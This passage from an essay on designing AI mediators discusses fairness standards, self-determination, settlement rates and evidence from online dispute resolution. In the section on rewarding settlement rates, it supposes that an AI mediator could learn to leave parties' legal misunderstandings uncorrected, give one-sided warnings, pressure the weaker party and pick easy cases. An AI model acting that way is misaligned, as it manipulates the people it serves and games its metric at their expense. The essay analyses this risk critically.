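The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that people always lie or that any particular mediation will fail. It also doesn't apply directly to the jersey dispute, which has several issues and a limited set of deals. The evidence that exaggeration helps a party there comes from working through the scores. The theorem also assumes the parties are free to refuse. The obstacle would disappear if they had committed to a procedure before learning what the object was worth to them, but people who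 come to mediation already know roughly what they want and can still leave.

The theorem is not a reason to prefer a different target either. Human mediators and AI mediators that aim only for settlement face the same private information. A mediator that judges the merits can check an order confirmation, but no document records how much an apology is worth to the buyer.

### How supporters reply

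Supporters of self-determination can point out that a party who sees the actual terms can refuse them, even if the points behind them were wrong. This protects people from deals that are worse than walking away, but it protects them less from exaggeration. A buyer offered the partial refund, which scores 57.5 instead of zero, would probably accept it without knowing that an honest report from the seller would have led to 70. The buyer's consent would be properly informed only if the mediator explained how it reached its recommendation and that it had not verified the seller's points.

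The parties should also consent to having an AI as their mediator. Bergen and Kraus told their system not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, but to answer honestly if asked. The students had agreed to take part in research, but a commercial service that gave its mediator the same instructions would not meet the recommendations of the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts.

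A mediator can deal with changing preferences by asking again, especially once tempers have cooled. Comparing whole deals is probably easier than dividing another 100 points. For example, the mediator could ask the seller to choose between a full refund with the seller's review left up and a partial refund with both reviews removed. If the answer changes the next day, the seller may need more time. Asking again catches confusion better than lies, because a careful liar can give the same answer twice. A mediator also puts pressure on the parties if it keeps asking until it hears a convenient answer.

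The mediator can also ask for reasons. A seller who puts 50 points on the refund might say that the shop is short of cash, and the mediator could ask to see the accounts. Bergen and Kraus built a milder form of questioning into the second version of their system, which asked students how likely their plans were to succeed and what they would do if a roommate saw things completely differently. Among 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The drop doesn't show that the students became more flexible, and the second version didn't produce a statistically significant improvement in trust like the one that followed the first. Such questions also give the mediator some influence over which wishes the parties keep, and self-determination is supposed to limit that influence.

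The most thorough reply is for the mediator to stop calculating deals and ask questions that help the parties find their own. The parties then have no formula to exploit, and exaggeration becomes an ordinary bargaining tactic again, which the other side can challenge. But the parties may overlook good trades. Bergen and Kraus acknowledge that their system, which talks to one party alone, can't find trades that depend on the other side's priorities. A mediator that talks to both sides can find them, but it must choose which ones to raise. Of the 44 jersey deals that leave both sides better off than an impasse, the parties will probably concentrate on the few the mediator mentions. It could reduce that influence by mentioning several deals that favour different sides and saying who gains most from each.

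## The case for answering for a fair outcome

Two parties can be pleased with a deal that harms other people, or one of them can sign a bad deal because the alternative is worse. Two papers in the *Vermont Law Review* disagreed over whether mediators are responsible for such outcomes. Lawrence Susskind argued in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981) that they are, at least in disputes over land, water and energy. Joseph Stulberg replied in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981) that anyone who took on this responsibility would no longer be a mediator.

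### The exchange of 1981

Susskind began with labour disputes, where people assume a mediator has done well if the union and the employer are satisfied and their agreement holds. That test is too narrow for a dispute over a dam. The parties may miss a better deal, and the habitat they lose may be gone for good. Their agreement may harm people who took no part in the mediation, including people not yet born. Even an informal settlement can become a precedent for others in a similar position.

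Susskind examined three disputes in which the mediator worked hard on the terms but didn't seem much concerned about the people left out. At Brayton Point in Massachusetts, where a power station was to switch from oil to coal, the negotiators tried to limit the damage but never seriously considered staying with oil, and Susskind warned that acid rain across the Northeast might get worse. In the Foothills dispute over Denver's water supply, the people who paid the water bills had no chance to choose a representative. Near Seattle, an agreement on the Snoqualmie River included limits on building that would push development elsewhere in the region.

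Susskind proposed judging mediation by seven criteria, adapted from a list by the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. The result should seem fair to the community, reconcile the parties' interests well enough to convince a neutral observer, fit past practice and set a good precedent. The process should be quick and cheap, and should improve the parties' relationship. The parties should also accept the terms willingly, a criterion that labour mediation had relied on almost entirely.

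Susskind concludes that a mediator must make sure someone represents and protects the interests of those who are absent, and must make the agreement as fair and stable as possible. If a party wants terms that would be unjust to anyone, present or absent, the mediator should probably withdraw. Susskind admitted that the mediator could lose the parties' trust by doing this. The three cases support the complaint better than the remedy. They show who was left out, but most of the harms were only predicted, and none of the mediators did what Susskind recommends.

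Stulberg replies that neutrality lets parties tell a mediator things they would hide from an opponent. The mediator in the Foothills dispute was a congressman who had publicly backed one side's position. A party might not tell such a mediator which compromises it could live with, and might suspect that the agenda or the meeting times favoured the other side. The congressman is an extreme example because he could also punish people politically, but a party that fears its preferred deal will fail a mediator's fairness test has a similar reason to keep quiet.

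Stulberg also asks "who authorized the mediator" to secure the best outcome. A mediator doesn't know who the absent people are, what they would have said or what they would have traded. To be sure that no better deal existed, the mediator would need to examine every technical solution and forecast its effects on jobs, taxes and schools. Lasting side effects also occur outside environmental disputes. A wage settlement might hold back public transport and so increase air pollution, yet nobody expects a labour mediator to block it. If a dispute needs someone to protect the public, Stulberg would choose a different procedure rather than invite "philosopher-kings" into mediation.

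Stulberg's hardest case is an employer and a union that agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should ask them whether the policy is lawful, whether they would want everyone to act on the same principle, whether their members and the authorities will let it stand, and whether it serves their interests. If they persist, the mediator can withdraw. Stulberg insists that the mediator then acts as a private moral agent, like a soldier who receives a monstrous order.

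Susskind and Stulberg would both let the mediator walk away, Susskind as a duty of the role and Stulberg as a matter of personal conscience. That distinction is hard to maintain for an AI mediator, because its developer shapes both how it mediates and when it refuses. If the developer gives no instruction about discriminatory agreements, the model's response will depend on what it learned in training.

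### Three ways to treat a norm

Ellen Waldman describes positions between these two in *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation* (1997). A norm here is a legal or social rule about how people should behave. She distinguishes mediators who invite the parties to generate their own norms, mediators who educate them about existing norms, and mediators who advocate including those norms in the agreement.

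In the jersey dispute, a norm-generating mediator would ask both parties what a decent seller does when a customer says the wrong item came. If both said the customer should return it for a refund, that would be the standard for their deal, whatever the law requires.

A norm-educating mediator would explain that goods generally have to match their description. In one conversation from Hale and colleagues, the seller relies on a notice that all sales are final. The mediator could point out that such a notice usually doesn't excuse sending something other than what was advertised. The parties would then know that the listing's wording matters, but could still ignore it and split the money.

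A norm-advocating mediator would go further and press for a full refund if an archived copy of the listing showed Bryant's name, even if a tired buyer was ready to take half. Without that copy, the mediator could not know what the rule required.

Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?* says the advocating mediator insists that any outcome honour the norm, which is a stronger description than Waldman's own summary. A developer would have to choose between the two versions, because a system that only argues for a refund lets the parties agree on something else, while one that insists on a refund would refuse to write up any other agreement. Two colleagues who don't get along can choose their own norms, but the article gives divorce as the typical setting for educating parties about norms, and discrimination and bioethics as settings for insisting on them.

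The article also suggests asking clients which approach they want, and an AI mediator could easily offer that choice as a setting. But the choice would fail in some of the cases where it is most needed. An employer who wanted to avoid discrimination law would choose the setting that left the law out, and a frightened employee might agree.

### What the law gives each side

The law affects what the parties will accept, even if the mediator never mentions it. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser describe how this works in divorce. Suppose courts always gave mothers custody and fathers two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal worse than that, so the rule gives each of them what Mnookin and Kornhauser call "bargaining chips". They might still agree on something else. A father could offer money for more time, or a mother who found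 full custody exhausting could offer him more time and ask for nothing in return.

The same thing happens in the jersey dispute if the parties' walk-away values come from a court instead of being zero. Suppose a court would rule only on the refund, leave both reviews up and order no apologies. If the buyer were certain to win, going to court would be worth 71 points to the buyer and 15.7 to the average seller. If the seller were certain to win, it would be worth 14 points to the buyer and 54.6 to the average seller. The table shows the deal with the highest Nash product in each of these cases and when the odds are even, ignoring the cost of going to court. Every deal includes both apologies.

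| Who would win in court | Deal | Buyer's score (gain over court) | Seller's score (gain over court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Full refund, both reviews removed | 86 (+15) | 45.4 (+29.7) |
| Even odds | Full refund, only buyer's review removed | 70 (+27.5) | 61.1 (+25.95) |
| Seller | Partial refund, only buyer's review removed | 41.5 (+27.5) | 80.55 (+25.95) |

None of these cases goes to court, yet the buyer scores more than twice as high with a winning claim as with a losing one. A mediator that uses the parties' real walk-away values therefore takes some account of the merits without judging them. The result may still be hard to call fair. In the last row, both sides do better than they would in court, but a seller who did nothing wrong pays the buyer half the price of the jersey to withdraw a review that makes a false accusation.

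Real courts are also slow, costly and hard to predict. Judges decide custody by the "best interests of the child", and Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that this standard gives parents little help in predicting the result. A parent who dislikes risk may accept less than half of the child's time to avoid an even chance of getting all or none of it. The parent who can least afford lawyers' fees may also settle for less. Two people with equally good claims can therefore settle for quite different amounts.

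The parties' beliefs about the law matter too. Suppose the jersey buyer has an 80% chance of recovering $75 and would spend $30 in fees and time, so the claim is worth $30 after costs. A buyer who thinks the chance is only 50% would value it at $7.50 and might take an offer of $10. A mediator that corrects the mistake raises the lowest refund the buyer should accept by $22.50, money the seller would keep if the mediator stayed silent.

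This is a good argument for at least educating the parties about the law. Stempel (2000) argues in *The Inevitability of the Eclectic* that people should ordinarily settle with some basic knowledge of what a court might do. The information won't always help the party who seems weaker. Irvine (2017), a mediator, observes in *Who are we helping?* that people who don't know the law often expect far more than a court would award. Knowledge of the law also reaches people unevenly. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small sample of divorced people, proposes that the law's influence depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they can ask for information. An AI mediator could give everyone the same explanation, which is an advantage only if the explanation is right.

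### Rival standards of a fair settlement

A developer who wants an AI mediator to answer for fairness still has to decide what fairness means.

Legal entitlement is the easiest standard to defend in public, because legislatures and courts made the rules and anyone can look them up. Under it, the jersey buyer gets $75 or nothing, depending on the listing. But the parties are also arguing about reviews and apologies, and a small-claims court could probably do little about those. The law can also be unfair. Many people would now object to the automatic maternal custody in Mnookin and Kornhauser's example, and a mediator aligned to legal entitlement would reproduce it in every settlement.

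A mediator can equalize the parties' gains without deciding who is telling the truth about the listing. In the earlier example, where gains were measured from an impasse worth zero and refunds could vary in small steps, this led to a refund of about $68 whoever was telling the truth. Equal gains are a sensible way to share a benefit when neither side has a better claim to it, but they are harder to justify when one side has cheated the other.

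A standard based on need would treat the nephew's illness as a reason to give the buyer a refund, or better still to get the nephew the right jersey quickly, even if the buyer misread the listing. But an honest seller would then be paying for an illness that had nothing to do with the sale. The seller may have needs too, and a mediator working by text chat could check very little of what either side told it.

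Suppose the seller described the jersey honestly and runs a profitable shop. The buyer would get nothing under the law, about $68 if both sides gain equally, and perhaps the full $75 based on need. If the seller instead lied and is close to bankruptcy, the buyer would get $75 under the law, still about $68 under equal gains, and perhaps less based on need. More data about the parties wouldn't settle which answer is fair, because the standards depend on different facts.

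A floor avoids much of this disagreement. The mediator refuses to help draft certain deals and leaves the rest to the parties. If the floor consists of forbidden terms instead of a minimum score, nobody has to compare the parties' points. For example, an AI mediator could refuse to write a discriminatory hiring rule or an apology that both sides know is false. The weakness of this approach is that it permits so much. A buyer with an excellent claim could still give it up for nothing, and people who want the mediator to answer for fairness would regard that as a failure.

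### Whose norm, and who checks it?

Ideas of fairness also vary between communities. Hale and colleagues collected disputes from many countries partly because people respond differently to an insult. In what researchers call honour cultures, people have to claim and defend their self-worth, while in dignity cultures an accusation is less of a threat. These are broad averages, but they suggest that being called a "fraud" in public could matter much more to one buyer than to another. Hale and Gratch warn that language models may take an overly Western perspective and so worsen outcomes in disputes between cultures. A norm-advocating mediator with that perspective would press the parties to accept it.

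Such mistakes are more serious when one AI mediates many disputes. If it wrongly treated "all sales final" as decisive, it could repeat the error in many cases, while each buyer would see only their own. The developer could correct the error everywhere at once, which nobody can do with human mediators, but only if someone compared the settlements and noticed the pattern. That is difficult because mediation is usually private.

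The mediator also lacks a judge's procedures. Susskind says the seven criteria were formulated for judges' decisions. A judge hears both sides' evidence in the open, but a mediator may hear, in a private caucus, an accusation that the accused party never gets to answer.

Supporters can respond by narrowing what they ask of the mediator. Mnookin and Kornhauser argue that courts should overrule divorcing parents' custody agreements only when they fall below the minimum standards that protect any child from neglect and abuse. They concede that parents make mistakes, but note that judges do too, and that it is often impossible to know which arrangement is best. The same reasoning suggests that an AI mediator should insist on a norm only where there is wide agreement about it and the facts are clear. This answers much of the worry about whose norms the mediator would apply, but it means the mediator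 would let many unfair deals stand.

Another response is for the mediator to disclose before the talks which standards it applies and what it will do if a deal falls short. Stulberg anticipated this and saw nothing wrong with it if the parties agreed, but thought they would be hiring an expert instead of a mediator. They would need to know, for instance, whether this person could do independent research, add items to the agenda or invite other people in. Similarly, if an AI mediator has internet access, the parties should know whether it may look up the archived listing without asking them, and what happens if it finds Bryant's name there.

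The mediator can also refer people elsewhere. It can tell the buyer that the claim looks worth taking to a lawyer, pause the talks or leave the question to a court. Stempel would let a mediator call off the mediation in pronounced cases. Referral leaves the judgment to people who have procedures for making it, and it works well when the dispute is over a pension or a serious injury. But when the dispute is over a $75 jersey, an hour of legal advice would cost more than the claim, so a buyer sent to a lawyer may give up.

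### Children and other absent people

The parties' consent doesn't justify harm to people who never consented, such as the jersey seller's future customers. Suppose the evidence shows that the seller changed the listing, so the mediator refuses to draft any deal that removes the buyer's review. The deal with the highest Nash product is then a full refund with both reviews left up and both apologies. The buyer would score 84 instead of 86, and the seller 30.8 instead of 45.4. Both would still do better than in court, and most of the loss from protecting customers would fall on the seller. However, the seller's false review of the buyer would also stay up.

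This case is unusually easy because anyone can see what the customers need. Stulberg's objection is much stronger for a dam, where the absent people disagree among themselves. After more than twenty years of environmental mediation, Susskind still listed it as an open question in *Building Consensus* whether fairness requires proxies for future generations. An AI system could write objections on behalf of absent people, but nobody would have authorised it to speak for them or to accept a compromise. It would be safer to put those objections to the parties as questions.

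Children are the clearest example of absent people with a great deal at stake. Under the law that Mnookin and Kornhauser describe, parents cannot bind a court on custody or child support, because the court has its own duty to the child. But judges approved nearly every agreement. Mnookin and Kornhauser cite studies from the 1970s which found that uncontested divorce hearings in Connecticut lasted four minutes on average, and that English courts changed where the child would live in 0.6% of uncontested cases. A judge who hears no disagreement has little information and only a vague standard to apply.

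The mediation may therefore be the last time anyone looks closely at the arrangement. Mnookin and Kornhauser observe that parents can trade time with a child for money. A parent might give up some weekends for higher payments, and the child may benefit if the money pays for a better home. But a mediator that scores deals only by the parents' points would recommend the trade whether or not the child benefited.

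Giving the child 100 points wouldn't solve this, because someone would have to guess how to divide them. An AI mediator could instead ask both parents how each proposal would affect the child's school, routine and contact with the other parent, and include their answers in the papers for the court. If an answer suggested neglect or abuse, the mediator should stop drafting and refer the case to someone with the power to investigate.

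## The case for getting disputes settled

A mediator that has to check every deal for fairness will sometimes hold up an agreement that both parties want. Supporters of settlement think most people in a dispute would rather finish it than wait for a fairness check, especially when only $75 is at stake. In their view, an AI mediator should aim for any deal both sides accept and leave the terms to the parties.

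Pursuing a dispute costs money, sometimes so much that a good claim isn't worth bringing. In *Platform Procedure*, Prescott and Sanchez (2020) give the example of a $200 claim that costs $100 to take to court. Suing makes financial sense only if the plaintiff has a better than even chance of winning, so someone with a 35% chance doesn't sue and gets nothing. Waiting is a burden too. Collin County in Texas started a pilot of online dispute resolution (ODR) for debt and small claims because a rise in filings had delayed trials, according to Shestowsky (2022).

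Settlement is also easy to measure, because a developer only has to check whether both parties said yes, not compare their points or choose a standard of fairness. Their agreement suggests that each expected the deal to be at least as good as walking away. Bush points out that even facilitative mediators aim for agreement, so this target wouldn't be unusual.

Some platforms also have more disputes than people could mediate. Rule, who used to run dispute resolution at eBay, has said it handles about 60 million disputes a year. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, found that alternative dispute resolution (ADR) sessions, meaning mediation and similar settlement meetings, lasted 56 minutes on average in Maryland's small claims courts. At that pace, eBay would need more than 30,000 full-time mediators.

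### Menus and hidden bids

eBay's software keeps the work manageable by limiting the choices. A buyer picks the problem from a menu, such as an item that doesn't match its description, and asks for a remedy, such as a refund. The seller can accept or offer something else. If they agree, the case can close without any member of staff reading it. If they don't, either can ask eBay to decide, so each side's walk-away value depends on how eBay would probably rule.

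A rule for closing disputes can also encourage new ones. eBay used to let a buyer and seller withdraw their feedback on each other if both agreed. This gave a seller with a bad review a reason to post one in return, to have something to trade. Bolton (2023), following earlier research on strategic behaviour under this rule, shows that a small design change can help traders resolve conflicts without distorting their feedback. In the jersey dispute, removing both reviews would count as a settlement even if the seller had posted the second one only to bargain with.

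Blind bidding, which services such as Cybersettle have used for insurance claims, suits disputes over a single sum. Suppose a claimant would take $8,000 and an insurer would pay $9,000. Each enters their figure, which the other never sees. If the insurer's figure is at least as high as the claimant's, the software splits the difference, so they settle at $8,500. If the figures don't overlap, both sides can go on bargaining without having revealed how far they would move. Some services also split small gaps if the parties agree to this beforehand. If they had agreed to accept a gap of up to 5%, bids of $9,400 from the claimant and $9,000 from the insurer might produce a settlement of $9,200.

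This is about as pure a settlement target as a system can have. The software doesn't assess who caused the accident, and it can't persuade either party. But it still rewards exaggeration. If the claimant enters $8,800 instead of $8,000, the settlement rises to $8,900. If the insurer also lowers its bid, to $8,300, the figures no longer overlap and the parties lose a deal that would have left them a combined $1,000 better off.

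Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, describes an experiment on ways to reduce this loss, planned for 3,200 people. Pairs divide 100 points. If they make no deal, each person receives a private fallback amount, drawn at random between 0 and 100. In the basic version, each person submits a hidden request. If the requests total more than 100, the talks fail. Otherwise, the software recommends that each person get their request plus half the remainder. For example, requests of 40 and 50 leave 10 points, so it recommends 45 and 55. Either person can refuse the recommendation.

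The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of bidding in 1983. If fallbacks are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each person's best strategy, when the other uses it too, is to request two-thirds of their own fallback plus 25 points. People with fallbacks of 30 and 50 would therefore request 45 and about 58, and their talks would fail even though they had 20 points to gain between them.

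In another version of Hakimov's experiment, an algorithm tries to rescue such deals by predicting people's real fallbacks from their requests. For example, if requests of 62 and 50 suggest fallbacks of 55 and 37, the algorithm splits the other 8 points equally and recommends 59 and 41. This could settle more disputes, but it treats everyone as exaggerating by a typical amount. Someone who asked for 50 and whose real fallback was 45 would lose by accepting. Hakimov later added a version that cuts requests by 50% more, with the same instructions and screens, so participants could not tell which version they were using. Hakimov has not posted agreement rates or payoffs, only a July 2026 update that requests did not differ significantly between the basic version and the first algorithmic one. The prospect of a rescue therefore doesn't seem to have made people ask for more.

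Smartsettle, a Canadian system, can handle several issues at once. Each party privately tells the server how much it values different outcomes, and the server looks for packages that suit both. In its version of blind bidding, the parties see each other's proposals but not what each would accept. Thiessen and Holt (2017), who work for the company, write that its suggestions "will objectively satisfy both parties". That depends on what the parties enter, and the jersey seller could gain by misreporting. Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2026), in *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*, note that a second issue can get round the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, so that a procedure finds every good deal and rewards honesty, but only in a limited range of cases.

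### What agreement did in Maryland

Maryland's courts offer mediation or a settlement conference on the day of a small claims trial. Researchers observed these sessions, questioned the parties before and after them, and phoned the parties three to six months later. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) reports that people who reached agreement were more satisfied with the process and the outcome, more likely to consider the outcome fair and workable, and more likely to say that the other side had taken responsibility and apologised. But agreement had no statistically significant effect on the long-term outcomes measured.

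Some of the immediate difference may be relief, and some may arise because easier disputes are more likely both to settle and to leave people satisfied. The researchers generally adjusted for hostility and case complexity, but they could not randomly assign who reached an agreement.

Charkoudian and colleagues, working on the same project, found a more lasting benefit. They compared ADR cases with similar cases heard on days when no mediator was available. A case that settled in ADR had a 21% predicted chance of returning to court for enforcement within a year, compared with 42% for all other cases. People who settled in ADR were also more likely to say, months later, that the outcome was working. The two findings can be reconciled because the 2016 report covers only people who tried ADR, while the second study also includes people who went to trial without it. Both findings are uncertain.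 In the second study, the researchers reached only 166 of 402 people for the later interview, and its lead author directed a mediation organisation.

In the second study, Charkoudian and colleagues adjusted for whether people had settled and found that ADR participants were more likely to say they could express themselves and that the underlying issues had come out. The predicted chance of considering the issues fully resolved was 65% after ADR and 45% after the ordinary court process. A programme that counted only agreements would miss these differences, and would record a session as a failure even if both people left with a better understanding of the dispute.

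### When courts move disputes online

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* (2019) describes online dispute resolution (ODR) as promising for high-volume cases such as traffic offences, small claims and low-conflict family matters. Good evidence of its effects is scarce. For *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings* (2023), Danser, Greiner and colleagues wanted to compare ODR with no ODR in two randomised trials but could not arrange it, so they randomised publicity for the platform instead. One trial added information about the platform to some citations and enrolled a single person in several months. The other sent postcards, which did not increase use of the platform. Where ODR was available, however, the postcards led more people to resolve their traffic citations, online or otherwise, and the effect was larger than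 such reminders usually have.

Results from a court in Franklin County, Ohio, look more encouraging, but online negotiation may not explain them. More than 40% of the court's roughly 6,000 small claims a year ended in a default judgment because one party didn't appear. Prescott and Sanchez found that the odds of default in city income tax cases nearly halved relative to other small claims after the court introduced ODR for them in 2016. Yet defendants used the platform in only 134 of 2,205 eligible cases. When Prescott and Sanchez accounted separately for the users, the odds of default in the remaining eligible cases were still about 43% lower. Online negotiation can't explain that drop, because those defendants didn't use the platform. Prescott and Sanchez acknowledge that the city's tax office may have changed how it treated these cases. The estimate also became smaller and less certain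 when they added information about the defendants. Prescott co-founded the company that built the platform and owns shares in it.

In West Valley City, Utah, defaults rose from about 43% to 59% of small claims resolutions after online dispute resolution began in 2018, according to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*. One borrower, Thompson, had never heard of the system and didn't log in. The court entered a default judgment, and Thompson had to pay a payday lender $324 in court fees on top of a debt of $671.42. The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) found no other jurisdiction where failing to register could automatically lead to a default judgment. Elsewhere, the case went to an ordinary hearing. The harm in Utah therefore came more from a court rule than from online negotiation, but anyone who counted only closed cases would think the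 rule was efficient.

A settlement rate also depends on which cases go into it. Big If True's *Some courts are using this online tool to end debt collection cases* (2020) reports that 949 referrals to ODR in New Mexico over nine months led to 22 agreements, or about 2%. The 70% rate on Quebec's consumer platform isn't directly comparable, because it covers consumer complaints rather than debt cases referred by a court. For *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms* (2022), The Markup asked roughly 80 American court agencies how often their systems produced settlements. Nineteen answered, and their results varied widely. Courts with poor results may have been less willing to reply.

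### Fiss against settlement

*Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) compares settlement to plea bargaining and concludes that it should be "neither encouraged nor praised". Fiss's main objection is that the richer party can use the cost of a trial to pay less than the claim is worth. Suppose an injured worker would win $10,000 in court but spend $3,000 on the case. The employer can offer a little over $7,000, and the worker has no financial reason to refuse. A worker who needs money for rent may accept less. A poorer party may also lack the information to judge what the claim is worth. Resources affect trials too, but a judge can ask questions and call witnesses to reduce the imbalance.

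Fiss also doubts that the person who agrees always speaks for the people affected. A chief executive might settle a lawsuit to hide embarrassing decisions that shareholders would want to know about. An AI mediator's record that an authorised employee clicked "accept" would not solve this problem. And private settlements leave no public finding. If a hundred buyers settle separately with the same jersey shop, no court will establish that its listings are false.

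Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, reply that this contrasts the public value of important cases with the need to resolve everyday annoyances, and note that Fiss invites the contrast. Fiss's examples include police brutality and claims against large corporations, which are very different from a dispute over a jersey. Moffitt (2010), in *Three Things To Be Against*, suspects that Fiss's article has changed few readers' minds in either direction, perhaps because readers have different cases in mind from the start.

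For small claims, supporters have a better reply, because the usual alternative to mediation may not be a careful judge. In Franklin County, it was often a default judgment, with no hearing of both sides. A defendant who negotiates a payment plan online is probably better off than one who never responds. But an ordinary case can still be unequal, as Thompson's was. Cheap mediation also doesn't remove the discount that Fiss describes, since the employer can still subtract $3,000 from its offer unless going to court becomes cheaper too.

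### Welsh on pressure to settle

In *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, Welsh (2001) argues that courts have changed what self-determination means. Its early supporters expected the parties to speak for themselves, choose the norms that mattered to them, devise their own options and decide whether to settle. As courts adopted mediation, lawyers took over most of this, leaving the parties to choose among the options their lawyers prepared.

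Even that last choice is at risk from what Welsh calls "muscle mediation", in which a mediator attacks a party's case or pushes particular terms to get a settlement. Parties who complain afterwards are unlikely to succeed. When litigants alleged that judges had coerced them in settlement conferences, courts generally refused to find coercion without outright threats or sanctions, and Welsh expects them to treat claims against mediators the same way.

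One answer is that some pressure can be useful. Many courts now require people to try mediation, and some of those people would never have tried it otherwise. Hedeen explains in *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2005) that they should remain free to leave without settling. Welsh also accepts that a mediator's assessment can help people make an informed choice. In another article, *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation* (2001), Welsh finds that lawyers' dominance and mediators' assessments don't necessarily conflict with what people consider a fair procedure. The danger is that a mediator gives an assessment to get a settlement, whether or not it informs anyone.

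Welsh proposes a mandatory three-day cooling-off period during which either party can withdraw from the settlement. Mediators could still give opinions, but pressure would be less effective because people who feel pushed into a deal are more likely to back out. An AI mediator could apply the rule automatically, and its developer could count only the settlements that survive the three days. However, the rule would make settlements less certain, because a party could threaten to withdraw unless it got better terms. The parties might also want a say in the process before it begins. More than twenty years after Welsh's article, Reilly (2023) finds in *The Unfulfilled Promise of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that courts still don't consistently ask parties even whether they would rather meet in person or online.

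### What a settlement rate would reward

A developer could train an AI mediator by rewarding it whenever the parties agree, or keep whichever version produces the most agreements. A developer could do either without wanting the system to behave badly.

The jersey buyer, for example, underestimates the chance of winning in court and so values a claim worth $30 at only $7.50. If the seller will pay at most $20, the two can settle only if the mediator leaves the mistake uncorrected. An AI mediator trained to reach settlements would tend to learn not to correct such mistakes. It might also privately warn each side about the weaknesses in that side's case without mentioning the strengths. Both parties would then end up too pessimistic, even if every warning were true.

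The system would also learn to push whichever party is more likely to give way. Suppose a claimant wants at least $9,500 and an insurer offers $9,000. The claimant has rent due on Friday, while the insurer can wait for months. If the claimant is more likely to give up the last $500, asking the claimant is the quickest way to a deal. Over thousands of cases, this would move money towards the parties who can wait longer. The developer has even less reason to correct this if the insurer pays for the platform.

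Choosing easy cases can raise a mediator's settlement rate without changing how it mediates. Suppose mediator A settles 90% of 80 easy cases and 40% of 20 hard ones, for an overall rate of 80%. Mediator B settles 95% of 20 easy cases and 50% of 80 hard ones. B does better on both kinds of case, but its overall rate is only 59%. A company that compared overall rates would keep A, and might start turning hard cases away.

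Supporters can reply that good mediation also raises the settlement rate. In Maryland, the only technique linked to more agreements was asking the parties for their own solutions. That finding is encouraging, but the mediators were volunteers in a programme with goals beyond settlement. A system that optimises the settlement rate would use whatever methods raise it, including ones a volunteer would be ashamed to use.

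### Agreement without satisfaction

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) present AgentMediation, a simulation in which language models play both the mediator and the parties. They ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator received the facts, proposed a solution and discussed it with the parties, normally for up to five rounds. In some runs, they gave every party the same style of behaviour. Accommodating parties put the others' interests ahead of their own, while collaborating parties pursued both.

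A mediation counted as a success only if every party accepted the final solution. Satisfaction is the parties' own rating of the result, from very low to very high, converted to a 0 to 100 scale. For the other two scores, a language model reviewed the whole mediation and rated how far the parties had converged on the key issues (consensus) and how likely they were to end up in court (litigation risk).

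| Parties' behaviour | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set style | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.10 | 76.25 | 19.00 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.67 | 75.25 | 19.25 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.73 | 60.75 | 25.50 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |

Chen and colleagues describe the accommodating result as "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The gap between 75.50 and 53.35 is weak evidence for this by itself, because the two scores measure different things and a gap of 16 points also appears when the parties have no set style. The comparison with collaborating parties is more informative, because accommodating parties settled almost as often but were nearly eight points less satisfied. Accommodating parties also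 had the lowest litigation risk of any group, so a developer who looked only at settlements and litigation risk would have good reason to build a mediator that makes people give in.

Models played these parties, so no one had money or a reputation at stake. A model playing an accommodating person may only be reproducing how it has learned such people talk. Chen and colleagues had legal experts compare 20 simulations with versions that experts had reconstructed from the case descriptions, since the real sessions were confidential. The evaluators saw no difference on most points, but in half the cases they thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively. Real disputants may be less articulate and harder to satisfy. The satisfaction scores are also the least reliable part of the evaluation. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement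 between the model and the experts was 0.358 for satisfaction, compared with 0.672 for litigation risk. Agreement among the experts themselves on satisfaction was only 0.344.

### Better measures

Measuring joint gains would at least distinguish a good trade from a poor one. But the jersey deal that gives the seller 100 points and the buyer 13 still reaches 86% of the highest possible total, so a developer who uses this measure also needs to check how the parties divide the gains. The measure works only if both sides report their priorities honestly.

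Compliance shows whether an agreement was realistic. In a study of eviction mediation summarised by Resolution Systems Institute, the parties completed the terms of more than half of the agreements, and those cases were dismissed. A third of the agreements led to an eviction judgment, and a quarter ended with a sheriff removing the tenant. A settlement rate would count every one of these agreements as a success. Tenants fared worse at trial, where 92% had judgments entered against them and 40% were forcibly removed, although tenants who could afford a payment plan may have been more likely to settle. Compliance is also weak evidence of fairness, because people often keep to a bad deal when breaking it would be worse.

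Return to court has a similar weakness. Charkoudian and colleagues counted appeals and motions to reopen a case, but also requests to garnish wages, which come from the party owed money. A low rate may mainly mean that creditors got paid. A buyer who gave up a good claim for $10 would probably never appear in the figures, because the settlement ended the case.

A developer could ask people a month after mediation, including those who left without a deal, whether they would make the same choice again. A buyer who turned down $10 for a claim worth $30 might well say yes, and the developer could then count that impasse in the mediator's favour.

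## Whether a mediator should give opinions and propose terms

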